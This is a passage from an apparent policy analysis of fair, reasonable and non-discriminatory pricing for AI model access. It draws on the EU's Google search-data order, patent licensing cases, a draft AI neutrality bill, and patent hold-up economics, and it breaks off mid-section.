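Google relied on patent practice to argue that a FRAND price is a range of commercial outcomes based on the value of what the buyer gets, and that the prices of comparable services should set a minimum. But it admitted that it had no obvious comparables. PPC Land reports that Google's internal estimates varied by method, and that the highest was $20 billion to $25 billion.

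The Commission rejected Google's benchmarks. One was syndication, in which a small search engine pays a large one for ready-made results. Very few companies sell this, so a lack of competition may have raised the price. Another was data that the research company ComScore collects from panels of users, which search engines do not buy to improve their results. Google also offered no way to adjust either price to fit its own data.

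In the *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission chose a cost-based price instead. Google may charge the extra cost of preparing, storing and transmitting the data, plus a return on the capital it needs to share it. That return cannot exceed the weighted average cost of capital of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is the average return that Alphabet's lenders and shareholders require. Google cannot charge for overheads, legal disputes or its past investment in collecting the data.

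The cap makes a large difference for a company as profitable as Google. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Annex C Profitability analysis* put Alphabet's cost of capital at 10% to 15% and Google's return on capital in general search above 40%. If Google spent €20 million on sharing systems, the cap would allow a return of €2 million to €3 million a year. The same capital would earn over €8 million a year at the search business's rate of return.

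Google may add a margin if it shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it. It may also add one if the buyer is very large, with EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. The margin cannot exceed Google Search's own operating margin, and small and medium-sized companies never pay it.

Each buyer pays a fixed fee for set-up costs and a variable fee for recurring ones. Buyers share the common costs equally. This is simple and stops Google from charging more to a buyer that gets more value from the data. But a search engine with 50,000 users pays the same share as one with 50 million, so a small company may still find the data expensive if few others join.

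The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), a comment on the April draft, objected that patent experience shows such prices are inherently indeterminate, with a range of reasonable results. The Samsung and Apple cases support that description, but an authority can still narrow the range. The Commission removed most of the argument about value by naming the costs that count, although the two sides can still disagree about the size of each cost.

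#### Who may buy the data, and for what

Google wanted to exclude AI chatbots, which it classed as virtual assistants. The Commission included any chatbot with a search function, because the part that finds and ranks web pages works like an ordinary search engine. ChatGPT and Claude could therefore qualify. Their owners would then buy Google's data at a regulated price while setting their own prices for access to their models.

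A buyer must have offered search in the EU for two consecutive years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in capital. It must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. Google can refuse companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by countries that pose serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks. It can also ask the Commission to exempt it from serving a particular company on public security grounds.

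Buyers may use the data only to develop and improve search. A chatbot company can use it to choose better web pages for its model to consult, a process called grounding. It cannot use the data to train the general-purpose model that writes the answer, to profile consumers for advertising or to copy Google's results systematically. It must keep the data in a separate environment, delete it after 13 months and pass none of it on. Access lasts up to five years and the data is at least seven days old, so buyers have a reason to build their own search technology.

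These limits make the low price easier to defend because Google is supplying an input only for search. The ban on training may still be hard to enforce, because a buyer is allowed to train a model to rank or retrieve pages if it checks that the model does not expose users. An auditor has to make sure that nothing from this work reaches the general-purpose model.

#### Audits on one side

An independent auditor must approve a buyer's safeguards before the buyer receives any data. The auditor checks them again within six months and then every year, and the Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a problem.

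Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo complained in an interview that Google faces no equivalent external audit of the costs and privacy filters it reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo is a search engine that wants the data, so it has an obvious interest in a lower price. The weakness is that no one has to audit Google's calculation, although the Commission receives it in full and may do so.

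This would also matter for models. In the worked example, suppose the provider counts $1 of its tool's sales costs as a cost of serving the model. Serving now appears to cost $4, and the tool's other costs appear to be $3. The cost-recovery price rises from $5 to $6 and the efficient component price from $8 to $9. At $9, the provider's tool still passes the imputation test on paper, but a competitor whose other costs are really $4 loses $1 per million tokens.

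#### The timetable and Google's challenge

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | Submit the application form and publish a page on how to apply |
| September 2026 | Provide draft licences and test samples, and submit cost estimates |
| November 2026 | Finish the anonymised dataset |
| January 2027 | Give the Commission and the search engines its final price |

Google challenged the order in court on 29 September 2026 and asked the court to suspend it, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). It warned of "irreversible harm" and argued that the measures lack adequate safeguards and users' consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The January deadline applies unless the court suspends the order.

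An American court has imposed a similar duty on Google after an antitrust case, with the price set at marginal cost. The details have taken a long time to settle there too. When Judge Amit Mehta declined to pause the order immediately, he wrote that the licence terms and the list of qualified competitors were "far from established", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

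### The search-data method applied to a model

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a technology-policy centre, expects the EU's measures to be a useful model for other jurisdictions. For AI models, the main difficulty is how to treat past investment. If an authority copied the Commission's basic formula, the access price in the worked example would be $3, plus a return on the servers if the $3 did not already include one. The formula would exclude the $2 for training, just as it excludes the cost of collecting search data.

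Google can bear that exclusion because it collects the data anyway while running a very profitable search business. A model provider trains its model to sell it, and access is one of its main products. At an access price of $3, strong competition between coding tools would push their price down to $7, which leaves nothing to pay for training.

The Commission's first exception covers this situation by allowing a margin when the owner cannot recover its investment from its own use. Google is very unlikely to be in that position. A model provider that depended on API sales could invoke the exception routinely, so the authority would still have to calculate a share of training costs and would arrive at a figure near $5. The list of permitted costs, the capped return and the duty to document the calculation would be easier to apply to model access.

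The Commission's objection to comparables also applies to model access. Three companies received 95% of American businesses' API spending, according to Menlo Ventures' 2026 estimates, so their contracts may include a premium for weak competition. Open-weight models offer a rough check. The companies that host them do not have to recover the cost of training, so their prices give some indication of the cost of serving a model. The comparison is imprecise because providers of closed models do not usually disclose the size of their models, and larger models cost more to run.

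### Leaving the price level free

The leading proposals for neutrality in model access avoid most of these calculations. Ramzanali and Rajan, and Besanson and Celani, would restrict discrimination between similar customers but let providers set their overall prices.

The search-data case supports this choice. Search engines will have waited almost three years after Google's duty began for a final price. Privacy caused much of that delay, and model access would not raise the same problem, but even the Commission's formal proceedings took nearly six months. If an authority needed that long for each new model, it would often finish after the model's replacement was on sale. Competition has also lowered prices without a regulator, as shown by the 21% monthly fall in Kharazian's data.

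Equal treatment among outside customers is not enough where the provider competes with all of them. In the worked example, if the provider charged every outside coding tool $10 for access and kept its own tool's price at $12, all the outside tools would lose money.

An authority could close this gap by applying the imputation test to the provider's own tool. The access price could then be at most $8. The authority would need to know the tool's revenue and other costs, but it would not have to allocate the cost of training, forecast sales or decide how much profit a provider deserves. The provider could still raise the tool's price and the access price together, for instance to $20 and $16, so the test protects competing developers better than it protects users. As long as several providers offer similar models, the risk of losing users to each other should limit such increases.

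The imputation test seems the better starting point for most model access. Cost recovery is more intrusive and easier to get wrong. It makes most sense for a model that developers demonstrably cannot do without, because competition then no longer limits the price. The imputation test still needs a rule for bundles. When one monthly subscription includes both a chatbot and a coding tool, the provider can make the coding tool pass by assigning more of the fee to it, so the authority would have to decide in advance how to divide the fee.

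## Non-discrimination between customers

An application developer can pay a reasonable price for model access and still lose its customers to a competitor that pays half as much or gets faster answers. The non-discrimination part of FRAND addresses this by comparing the terms different customers receive, so a court does not have to work out what the technology is worth. Patent courts disagree about which companies to compare and how far their terms may differ. The comparison is harder for model access, because two developers who pay the same price may receive very different service.

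### Whether every licensee gets the best rate

In July 2016, Unwired Planet licensed its patents to Samsung at a much lower rate than Mr Justice Birss later set for Huawei. Huawei wanted Samsung's rate and argued for a "hard-edged" reading of non-discrimination, under which a patent owner must give similarly situated companies the same or similar terms unless it has an objective reason to treat them differently. In practice, this would make the lowest rate that any of them obtained available to all.

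The UK Supreme Court rejected this reading in the same judgment that upheld the worldwide licence. According to the official press summary of *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020), the promise contains a single obligation, not separate duties to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The patent owner must make one royalty price list available to everyone, based on the market value of its patents and not on the characteristics of individual licensees. But it may charge one company less than the list price. Birss had called this approach "general" non-discrimination.

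ETSI's history supported the court. A 1993 draft of the undertaking required the patent owner to tell its licensees when it gave someone else clearly better terms in comparable circumstances, and to let them ask for those terms. ETSI removed this clause in 1994, and the court refused to restore it through interpretation.

The court also had commercial reasons. Unwired Planet was short of money when it dealt with Samsung, and Samsung used this to push the rate down. Suppose the FRAND rate is 20 cents per phone, but a patent owner that urgently needs cash accepts 8 cents from a company that will sell 100 million phones. The deal raises $8 million. If ten similar companies could then demand the same rate, the owner would lose $12 million from each, or $120 million in total, so it would probably not make the deal. An owner may also want to give its first licensee a discount, because the first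 licence helps persuade other companies to sign.

In the example, this flexibility means that a competitor with the same sales as Samsung pays $12 million more for the same patents and has no claim under the FRAND promise. The Supreme Court left any harm to competition to be dealt with under competition law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view of equal rates in *Sisvel v Haier*. Tsilikas (2020) reports in *The New Landscape in FRAND Litigation* that a patent owner does not have to offer all licensees a "uniform tariff".

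### TCL v Ericsson

Three years before the Supreme Court's judgment, a federal court in California gave individual licensees more protection under the same ETSI promise. TCL, a Chinese phone maker, complained about the rates Ericsson offered it. Ericsson argued that different rates were discriminatory only if they harmed competition. The court disagreed and held that harm to the company with the worse offer was enough (Contreras and Gilbert, *Non-Discrimination*, 2020). Ericsson had to offer similarly situated companies rates that were "like, or close to like".

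The Californian court agreed with the English judges that a licensee has no automatic right to the best rate, but the two approaches treat an unusually cheap licence differently. Once an English judge has decided that the 8-cent licence is poor evidence of the patents' value, it no longer matters. In California, the patent owner would probably still have to explain why a similar company was paying two and a half times as much.

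No appeal court has decided whether the Californian approach is right. The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, set aside the FRAND analysis in 2019 because the trial judge had decided what TCL owed for past sales without a jury. The judge's reasoning on non-discrimination therefore has no binding force. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *TCL Communication Technology Holdings Ltd. v. Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson*, the appeal court did not address Ericsson's other objections.

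### Similar companies and volume discounts

Whether companies are similarly situated depends on which differences count. The Californian court compared TCL with every phone maker well established in the world market, including several that sold far more phones. Ericsson could not justify a higher rate by citing a company's finances, brand, efficiency, operating system or shops. Higher sales alone did not justify a lower rate. However, companies that sold only in separate regions could pay different rates. English courts look at the kind of licence a company needs, and Huawei and Samsung both needed a worldwide licence for similar products.

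Both approaches make large volume discounts hard to defend. A patent owner saves some negotiating costs by dealing with one large phone maker rather than ten small ones, but licensing involves no manufacturing that gets cheaper in bulk. In *InterDigital v Lenovo*, InterDigital said that sales volume justified discounts from its published "program rates" of about 80% for Samsung, 60% for Apple and 30% for Lenovo. Mishcon de Reya's *InterDigital v Lenovo* (2023), a law firm's note on the trial judgment, reports that the rates in seven licences with the largest phone makers were only 20% to 40% of the published ones.

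Mr Justice Mellor found no economic justification for volume discounts of 60% to 80%. He thought they served mainly to make the published rates look credible, and that they discriminated against smaller licensees. But he accepted discounts for early payment. At 8% interest, for example, five yearly payments of $2 million are worth about $8 million today, so a company that pays $8 million now is treated no better than one that pays in instalments.

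Courts have not settled how much a licensee's size should matter. The Munich judges gave Samsung a 30% discount, largely for its size. That is difficult to reconcile with the English principle, which Mishcon de Reya traces to Birss, that a small new entrant should not pay a higher rate than a large established company.

### Chip makers, phone makers and customers' customers

A patent owner usually prefers to license the phone maker, even if the chip inside the phone carries out most of the patented invention, because it can then base its royalty on the price of the phone. Licensing the chip maker might also leave the owner with nothing to charge the phone maker for, because under the rule of patent exhaustion, an authorised sale uses up the owner's patent rights in the product sold.

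Chip makers argue that a patent owner discriminates if it licenses phone makers but refuses to license chip makers. Lawyers call this dispute "level discrimination" or "license to all", and Contreras and Gilbert treat it as separate from the question of equal rates. The main American case is *FTC v Qualcomm*, in which the Federal Trade Commission challenged Qualcomm's refusal to license rival chip makers. The trial court held that Qualcomm's promises to two standards bodies required it to license those rivals. An appeal court reversed the decision in August 2020. It found that antitrust law did not require Qualcomm to license its rivals, and it set aside the ruling on the promises without deciding what they required.

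Exhaustion would not be a problem for a model provider, because it can charge for every token no matter who sends the request. But a provider that promised equal treatment would still have to specify how far down the supply chain the promise reached. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had acted to curtail the AI company xAI's use of the coding tool Cursor. xAI was Cursor's customer, so a promise that protected only Anthropic's direct customers might not help it. Cursor would also suffer, since a coding tool is worth less if its supplier can decide who may use it.

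### The case for a stronger rule

Contreras, a law professor, and Gilbert, an economist, think courts should give more weight to non-discrimination because judges have failed to agree on what is reasonable. A judge can check for equal treatment by comparing licences, without first choosing a total royalty for the whole standard. Contreras and Gilbert consider four possible meanings of the rule, which the table applies to a hypothetical patent owner that charges one phone maker 20 cents per device, a competing phone maker 10 cents and a carmaker $3.

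| Meaning of non-discrimination | The two phone makers | The carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same royalty | Breach | Breach |
| Royalties may differ unless this harms competition among licensees | Breach only if the gap distorts competition between them | Probably no breach |
| Royalties may differ if this promotes use of the standard | No breach if the lower rate brings in a company that would otherwise stay out | No breach if a separate rate helps the standard spread to cars |
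| Royalties may differ if the licensees do not compete | Breach | No breach |

Even "the same royalty" is ambiguous, since equal percentages produce unequal payments on phones with different prices.

Contreras and Gilbert object to a rule under which discrimination breaches FRAND only if it harms competition. Competition law applies whether or not a patent owner has made a FRAND promise, so under that rule the promise would be pointless. Competition law also varies between countries, while the licence is usually worldwide. They see some merit in letting royalties differ to promote a standard. But they warn that charging each company the most it can pay leaves less money for improving products, and that small entrants may suffer most. They would let companies in different markets pay different royalties, but require similar rates for similar products in the same region.

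Contreras and Gilbert also want the rule to apply over time. The English and Californian judgments do not stop an owner that treats everyone equally today from doubling its rates once companies have invested in the standard. They therefore propose that owners publish binding royalty schedules while engineers are still writing the standard, with caps on later increases. The schedules could include volume discounts, since everyone would see the terms in advance. Implementers would also find it harder to refuse payment by arguing that the rate might not be FRAND.

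Standards bodies have shown little interest in compulsory disclosure. VITA, which develops standards for aviation and defence electronics, began requiring its members to disclose their maximum royalties before a vote. Contreras and Gilbert knew of no other body that had done the same in the following thirteen years. They mention opposition from large patent owners and a reluctance to set prices before anyone knows what a standard will be worth.

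Model providers' published list prices give customers some protection against discrimination, but they leave out negotiated discounts and do not limit the price of the next model.

### A draft neutrality law for models

Ramzanali and Rajan turn their neutrality proposal into a sample bill for Congress. Its central rule forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers and is modelled on American telecoms law from 1934. Other clauses deal with particular practices.

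| Subject | What the bill would require of a provider |
|---|---|
| Charges | No unreasonable discrimination in prices, fees, discounts or free trials |
| Speed and reliability | No unreasonable discrimination in response times, reliability or uptime |
| Rate limits | No unreasonable discrimination in how much customers may use |
| Versions | No unreasonable discrimination in which model versions customers can get |
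| Affiliates | The same duties when customers include its own businesses, its investors, companies it has invested in or its partners |
| Scarce computing power | No priority for those affiliates |
| Bundling | No bundles of model access with a product that is not needed to provide it |
| Switching | No fees for moving to another model or using several at once |
| Customer data | No use of private business information from a customer's application to compete with it |
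| Publication | Public prices and discounts, and public policies on service quality and refusals |

The clause on computing power addresses a practice documented at another level of the industry. Ramzanali and Rajan report an FTC finding that a large cloud company had given a model developer it partnered with priority over a start-up for access to leading chips. Suppose a model provider can handle 100 requests a second, but its own coding tool sends 60 and outside developers send 80. If the provider shares capacity in proportion to demand, it handles about 71% of each group's requests. If it serves its own tool first, it handles only 50% of the outside developers' requests.

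The bill covers almost every provider, with exceptions for security and legal compliance. It has no market-power threshold, so it would apply to a new company with ten customers as well as to Anthropic. It also defines a foundation model very broadly, as a component that uses AI and computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which could include a small translation model. This breadth lets the authority avoid disputes about market shares, but it gives small providers duties that seem unnecessary, since a developer who dislikes their terms can easily go elsewhere. Besanson and Celani would impose duties only on providers whose customers depend on them, which fits the rule's purpose better but requires more evidence.

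The bill also does not cap prices or limit later increases. Contreras and Gilbert consider a limit on later increases necessary to stop an owner from exploiting customers who have already invested.

Two other clauses need more work. The bundling clause appears to forbid bundles even when customers can buy each part separately. Read literally, it might stop Anthropic from selling a chatbot and Claude Code in one subscription. A narrower clause could ban bundles only when customers cannot buy model access alone at a reasonable price.

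The publication clause would help developers find out whether a competitor pays less, but it would also show each provider what its rivals charge. If OpenAI gave a bank 25% off to win it from Anthropic, Anthropic could see the discount and match it. Secret discounts are one way suppliers compete in a market with only a few large ones, and OpenAI might not offer a discount that its rivals could copy immediately. Providers could instead send individual contracts to a regulator and publish only their general rules for discounts.

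### Three customers under the bill

#### A large buyer

A model provider can have better reasons than a patent owner for a volume discount. Suppose the provider charges $8 per million tokens, and its servers are busy 60% of the time and cost $3 per million tokens. A large customer agrees to send a steady flow of requests, which keeps the same servers busy 90% of the time and lowers their cost to $2 per million tokens. That saving justifies a discount of $1, or 12.5%. A 30% discount would be $2.40, so the provider would need another reason for the remaining $1.40.

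The bill does not state whether customers who buy different volumes are similarly situated. *Net Neutrality for AI*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's short statement of the proposal, would let providers offer different levels of service on the open market but bar them from discriminating among customers at the same level. A published discount for anyone who buys a trillion tokens a month would probably be allowed, but it should not be if the provider chose that number because only its own partner could reach it.

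#### A start-up that the provider partly owns

OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal-technology company that uses models from OpenAI and other developers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups, though they do not show that it has done so.

Suppose a provider owns 10% of a legal start-up and charges it $6 per million tokens, while similar companies pay $8. At 50 billion tokens a month, the discount is worth $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The bill would treat this as discrimination unless the provider could justify it. The provider has less incentive to offer the discount than if it owned the whole start-up, because it bears the full $1.2 million but gets only a tenth of any increase in the start-up's value. To recoup a year's discount, it would need the start-up to become at least $12 million more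 valuable as a result.

The provider could also invest $1.2 million in the start-up and let it spend the money on tokens at full price. Prices would be equal, but the start-up would have received the same help in exchange for shares. Ramzanali and Rajan mention such financing as a possible problem that may need further rules. Such financing would be hard to ban without discouraging ordinary investment, because every investor's money helps a start-up pay its bills.

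#### A customer that a rival is about to buy

Ramzanali and Rajan intend the bill to prevent a repeat of Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf. A provider could answer that a company about to join a rival is not similarly situated to an independent developer. The patent cases support Ramzanali and Rajan, because in those cases whether companies are similarly situated depends on the licences they need rather than on who owns the companies. Samsung and ZTE license patents to each other even though they compete in the phone market.

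Patents are public, so a licence reveals no technical secrets, but a model provider may share unreleased versions or confidential plans with a large customer and has good reason to keep those from a rival. It could withhold them and still sell API access on ordinary terms. A better bill would list which differences make customers dissimilar, so that a provider could not cut off a customer entirely because it might be acquired.

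The same issue arises with the coding tool Cursor. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote in May that SpaceX, which owns xAI, would probably buy Cursor. If it did, the bill would require xAI to offer competing coding tools the same terms for its Grok models as Cursor gets. The bill would also bar other providers from cutting Cursor off just because of its new owner. But Cursor could still make Grok its default model and hide Claude in a menu, since the bill regulates how a provider treats its customers, not which models an application recommends.

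### Equal prices and unequal service

Equal prices do little to ensure equal treatment when the provider owns one of the customers, because the provider is then paying itself. The imputation test addresses that problem, but no price test would detect slower service to the other customers.

Besanson and Celani expect a provider that wants to weaken its competitors to do so mainly through the service it gives them. Research they cite suggests the provider may prefer rivals to be "living but not thriving", because it then keeps a wide range of products on its platform while facing less competition.

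Under the proposed rule of service-quality parity, a provider would have to give similarly situated outside customers service that is not materially worse than its own products receive. An auditor would send repeated test requests and compare customers in the same region and on the same contract tier, using similar requests at times of similar load. The auditor would record response times, errors and quota denials, which are requests that the provider refuses because a customer has used up its allowance.

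Besanson and Celani suggest investigating a gap of more than 15% that persists over a rolling seven-day period, unless the provider has documented an objective reason. They apply this threshold to denial rates and to the 95th and 99th percentiles of response time. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of requests finish. If it is 2.0 seconds for the provider's own product, a developer's figure above 2.3 seconds would exceed the threshold.

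The slowest requests matter because an AI agent may make dozens of requests to finish one task. If 5% of requests are slow, independently of one another, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 92% chance of at least one slow one. The average response time might not show this.

Besanson and Celani offer the 15% as an example and have not measured any provider's service. A rule for denials should also consider the absolute difference, because a larger percentage gap can mean fewer additional refusals. A rise in denials from 0.10% to 0.12% is a 20% gap but means only one more refusal in every 5,000 requests, while a rise from 10% to 11% is a 10% gap but means one more in every 100.

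A seven-day period could also produce false alarms, because for a developer that sends 1,000 requests a week, the 99th percentile depends on the slowest ten, and one bad minute could affect them all. It could miss short failures as well. An hour of poor service during a competitor's product launch would affect only about 0.6% of a week's requests if traffic were even, and might barely change either percentile. The audit would need a minimum number of requests and a separate check for short failures at important times.

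### Innocent causes and hidden ones

A provider's own product may be faster for good reasons. It may run in the same data centre as the model (co-location) or use a shared cache, which stores earlier work so the model need not repeat it. Its requests may also pass through fewer machines. In the example above, suppose the longer route taken by the developer's requests accounts for 0.25 seconds of the 0.4-second gap. The unexplained gap is then 0.15 seconds, or 7.5%, which is below the threshold.

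Besanson and Celani would remove such causes from the comparison and look for any remaining gap. This avoids punishing a provider for efficient engineering, but it could excuse an advantage the provider has chosen to keep for itself. If a developer offered to pay for space in the same data centre, the provider should need a reason to refuse.

Outside developers can measure only part of this. They can time their own requests and count errors and denials. They can also time Claude Code, but that time includes the tool's own work, and they may not know which settings it uses or how much text it sends to the model. They cannot see whether the provider puts its own requests first in the queue or how busy the servers are. An auditor would therefore need the provider's records. Besanson and Celani think the audit could work without access to the model's weights or users' private data.

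They would also require records of the tools and services the model chooses for a user. For example, if an agent building an online shop had to choose a payment service, the records would show which services it could have chosen, which one it chose, and whether a commercial deal affected the choice. Without these records, a payment company might pay the same price for model access as everyone else and never learn why agents seldom recommend it.

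Other advantages may not appear in any service record. A provider can train its model on tasks that use its own coding tool, so that the model makes fewer mistakes with that tool than with a competitor's. Response times and denial rates would be the same for both tools. An auditor could detect the difference by testing both tools on the same programming tasks, but would then have to decide whether the provider had favoured its own tool or designed a better one.

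## Hold-up and hold-out

A supplier can also exploit a customer by threatening to withdraw the technology altogether. This becomes hold-up when the supplier uses the threat to charge more than the technology was worth before the customer invested in it. Patent courts limit hold-up by restricting injunctions, but this makes it easier for a phone maker to hold out, which means using the patents while putting off payment. Application developers face a real risk of hold-up. They have almost no chance to hold out, because a model provider can end the service without going to court.

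### How an injunction raises the royalty

Once a standard requires a patented technique, phone makers design products that use it, order components and sign contracts with networks. An injunction at that point would stop them from selling the whole phone, so they would pay far more to avoid it than the technique is worth.

In *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, Lemley and Shapiro (2007) calculated how hold-up affects the royalty for a single patented feature in a complex product. In their example, the feature is worth $1 more per unit than the best alternative, and the manufacturer earns a margin of $10 per unit. The patent holder and the manufacturer have equal bargaining power, so they split the gains from any deal in half. Without hold-up, a patent that was certain to be valid would earn a royalty of 50 cents per unit. A patent with a 40% chance of winning in court would earn 40% of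 that, or 20 cents, which is the benchmark for measuring hold-up.

Now suppose the manufacturer is already selling the product, loses in court and faces an injunction. It could redesign the product to avoid the patent, but it would lose 10% of its sales in the meantime. A licence would save it three costs.

| Cost per unit without a licence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the patented feature | $1.00 |
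| Redesign | $0.20 |
| Profit on lost sales (10% of the remaining $9 margin) | $0.90 |
| Total | $2.10 |

The owner's half is $1.05. Before the trial there is only a 40% chance of reaching this point, so the two companies settle on 42 cents, more than double the benchmark. The general formula is:

overcharge = C + L × (M − V) / V

V is the value of the feature per unit, M is the margin per unit, L is the fraction of sales lost to the injunction, and C is the redesign cost as a fraction of V. In the example, the overcharge is 20% + 90% = 110%. Most of it comes from the profit on the rest of the product, to which the patent owner contributed nothing.

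The effect is larger for an SEP because the manufacturer cannot redesign its product to avoid the patent. If the manufacturer would lose all its sales, the same formula gives an overcharge of 900%, which raises the royalty from 20 cents to $2.

Negotiating before anyone has invested helps, but an owner can still overcharge for a weak patent, even if it declares the patent before the standard is final. A manufacturer that fails to reach an early deal can leave the feature out, but it then gives up the full $1 of value even if the patent would have turned out to be invalid. It would therefore pay 50 cents to use the feature. If the owner has a 50% chance of winning in court, that is twice the benchmark of 25 cents.

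Sidak (2008), in *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, objected that the model assigns all the bargaining power to the patent owner. This objection looks weak because the published example splits the gains equally, and the percentage overcharge is the same however the companies split them. A more serious objection from Sidak is that an inventor spends money before anyone knows whether the invention will work, while manufacturers can wait and see. The option to wait is valuable to manufacturers, so a benchmark that leaves it out is too low.

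The model also covers single patents, whereas SEP holders usually license whole portfolios, and it omits the FRAND promise. That promise prevents the overcharge only if a court will enforce it before an injunction forces the manufacturer to settle.

### Royalty stacking

Several patent owners can make the same threat against one product. If a product used ten features like the one in the example, the royalties would total about $4.20 per unit instead of $2. The true total would be slightly lower, because each royalty reduces the profit that the next owner can threaten.

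Lemley and Shapiro's main example was 3G. Forty-one companies owned patents declared essential to its two main standards, and four of them owned three quarters of the patents. Estimates of the total royalty were as high as 30% of a phone's price. However, that figure was the sum of the owners' opening demands, and many phone makers pay less because they license their own patents in return. Another estimate, which accounted for such exchanges but covered only internet functions, was about 20%.

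Lemley and Shapiro also warned that hold-up can spread through the courts. If companies pay too much because they fear an injunction, and judges then treat those licences as evidence of a reasonable royalty, the court's figure will also be too high. The next patent owner can use that figure to ask for more. Elhauge (2008) argued in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?* that basing damages on past licences makes underpayment worse, and that stacked royalties tend to be at or below the best level for society. Whether past licences make the court's figure too high or too low depends on who was under pressure when the companies signed them. In the Optis case, Qualcomm's licence to Apple was too expensive, and most of Apple's other licences were probably too cheap.

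Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded Lemley and Shapiro's research. All six make products that use other companies' patents. Lemley and Shapiro state in the article that the conclusions are their own.

### How hold-out lowers it

Suppose a phone maker would owe $100 million for a FRAND licence but refuses to sign. If the patent owner sues, the phone maker has a 60% chance of losing and having to pay the same $100 million with interest. Before interest, it pays $60 million on average, so even with $15 million in legal fees, refusing is $25 million cheaper than signing. If the owner cannot afford to sue, the phone maker pays nothing.

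A phone maker that delays taking a licence risks an outcome little worse than the licence it should have taken at the start. A court can increase that risk by threatening stronger remedies, such as an injunction or higher damages for deliberate infringement. Time limits can make delay even more attractive by barring claims for old sales.

A company that refuses a licence may have good reason to think the patent is invalid, so refusal is not always hold-out. The benchmark above includes a discount for that possibility, but whether a phone maker can reasonably offer less than $100 million depends on how that figure was calculated. If it is the price of patents that are certainly valid, a phone maker with a 40% chance of winning can reasonably offer less. If it comes from licences that other companies signed while validity was uncertain, it already includes the discount, and a phone maker that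 litigates is trying to get the same discount twice.

### Injunctions after eBay

Until 2006, American courts granted an injunction almost automatically once they had found infringement. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *eBay v MercExchange*. A patent owner must now show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not be adequate compensation, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. An SEP holder has particular trouble showing that money would be inadequate, because it has promised to license anyone who pays.

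Without an injunction, the redesign cost and lost sales drop out of Lemley and Shapiro's formula, and the overcharge falls to zero as long as the court sets a reasonable royalty. They also suggested a milder remedy, in which the court grants the injunction but delays it until the manufacturer has had time to redesign. In the example, this would prevent the lost sales and cut the overcharge from 110% to 20%.

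The decision did not end the threat for companies that sell worldwide. German courts still readily grant injunctions, and the US International Trade Commission can block imports without applying the *eBay* test. In 2013 the Obama administration overruled a Commission order that would have banned some older Apple products over a Samsung SEP.

*eBay* also made hold-out less risky in the United States, because an implementer that loses in court can usually keep selling. But the Federal Circuit said in *Apple v Motorola* (2014) that an injunction might be justified against an infringer that refuses a FRAND royalty or delays unreasonably.

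### Evidence from prices and court files

If hold-up seriously slowed innovation, products that depend on SEPs should improve more slowly than others. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015) tested this in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*, using US price data adjusted for quality and inflation, so a phone that costs the same as last year's but works better counts as cheaper.

From 1997 to 2013, the prices of seven groups of products that rely on SEPs fell by an average of 14% a year. Telephone equipment prices fell by 10% a year, television prices by 19% and portable computer prices by 31%. The price of new cars, which use many patents but few essential ones, fell by less than 3%. The price of electricity, which has been used as a textbook case of an industry prone to hold-up, barely changed.

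Electronics might simply improve faster than cars, so Galetovic and colleagues also compared digital products with one another. From 2004 to 2013, laptop prices fell by 26% a year and desktop prices by 25%, while prices of mainframes and other multi-user computers, which rely much less on SEPs, fell by 14%. They then used *eBay* as a natural experiment. If injunctions had been holding back SEP-reliant products, their prices should have fallen faster relative to other products after 2006. They found no such change, even after adjusting for each product's earlier trend.

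According to Compass Lexecon (2022), an economic consultancy, critics reply that the right comparison is with a world without hold-up, which nobody can observe. The objection has merit. Suppose phone prices fell by 10% a year but would have fallen by 12% without hold-up. After 16 years, phones would cost about 43% more than they would have otherwise, even though their prices had fallen by more than 80%.

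The *eBay* test comes closer to answering the critics because it measures change after the threat of injunctions weakened. But it could easily miss a moderate effect, because it covers only a few product groups, many licences signed before 2006 were still running, and phone makers still faced injunctions abroad.

Hartline and Barblan (2016), in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory*, found that none of the predicted harm to competition had appeared in 3G and 4G phones. Galetovic and Haber (2017), in *The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory*, argued that patent hold-up theory confuses hold-up with monopoly power. A monopolist can charge every buyer a high price, including one that has not yet invested anything, whereas hold-up exploits investments a particular buyer has already made. A long-term contract signed in advance can prevent hold-up but does little about a monopoly.

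Love, Lefouili and Helmers examined the court files of American SEP cases from 2010 to 2019 and found signs of opportunism by the patent owner in about three quarters of them. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary licensing, because companies agree most licences without a lawsuit and the disputes that reach court are probably the most hostile. The files also contain less evidence of hold-out, because a small patent owner that gives up without suing never appears in them.

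The price data make it hard to believe that hold-up severely damaged the phone industry. But they don't rule out overcharging in particular licences, and Qualcomm's licence to Apple shows how it can happen.

### The steps in Huawei v ZTE

European courts try to control both problems by judging how each side negotiated. In the case behind *Huawei v ZTE*, Huawei had declared a 4G patent essential and promised FRAND terms. After licence talks with ZTE failed, it asked a court in Düsseldorf for an injunction. The EU's Court of Justice set out the steps in 2015:

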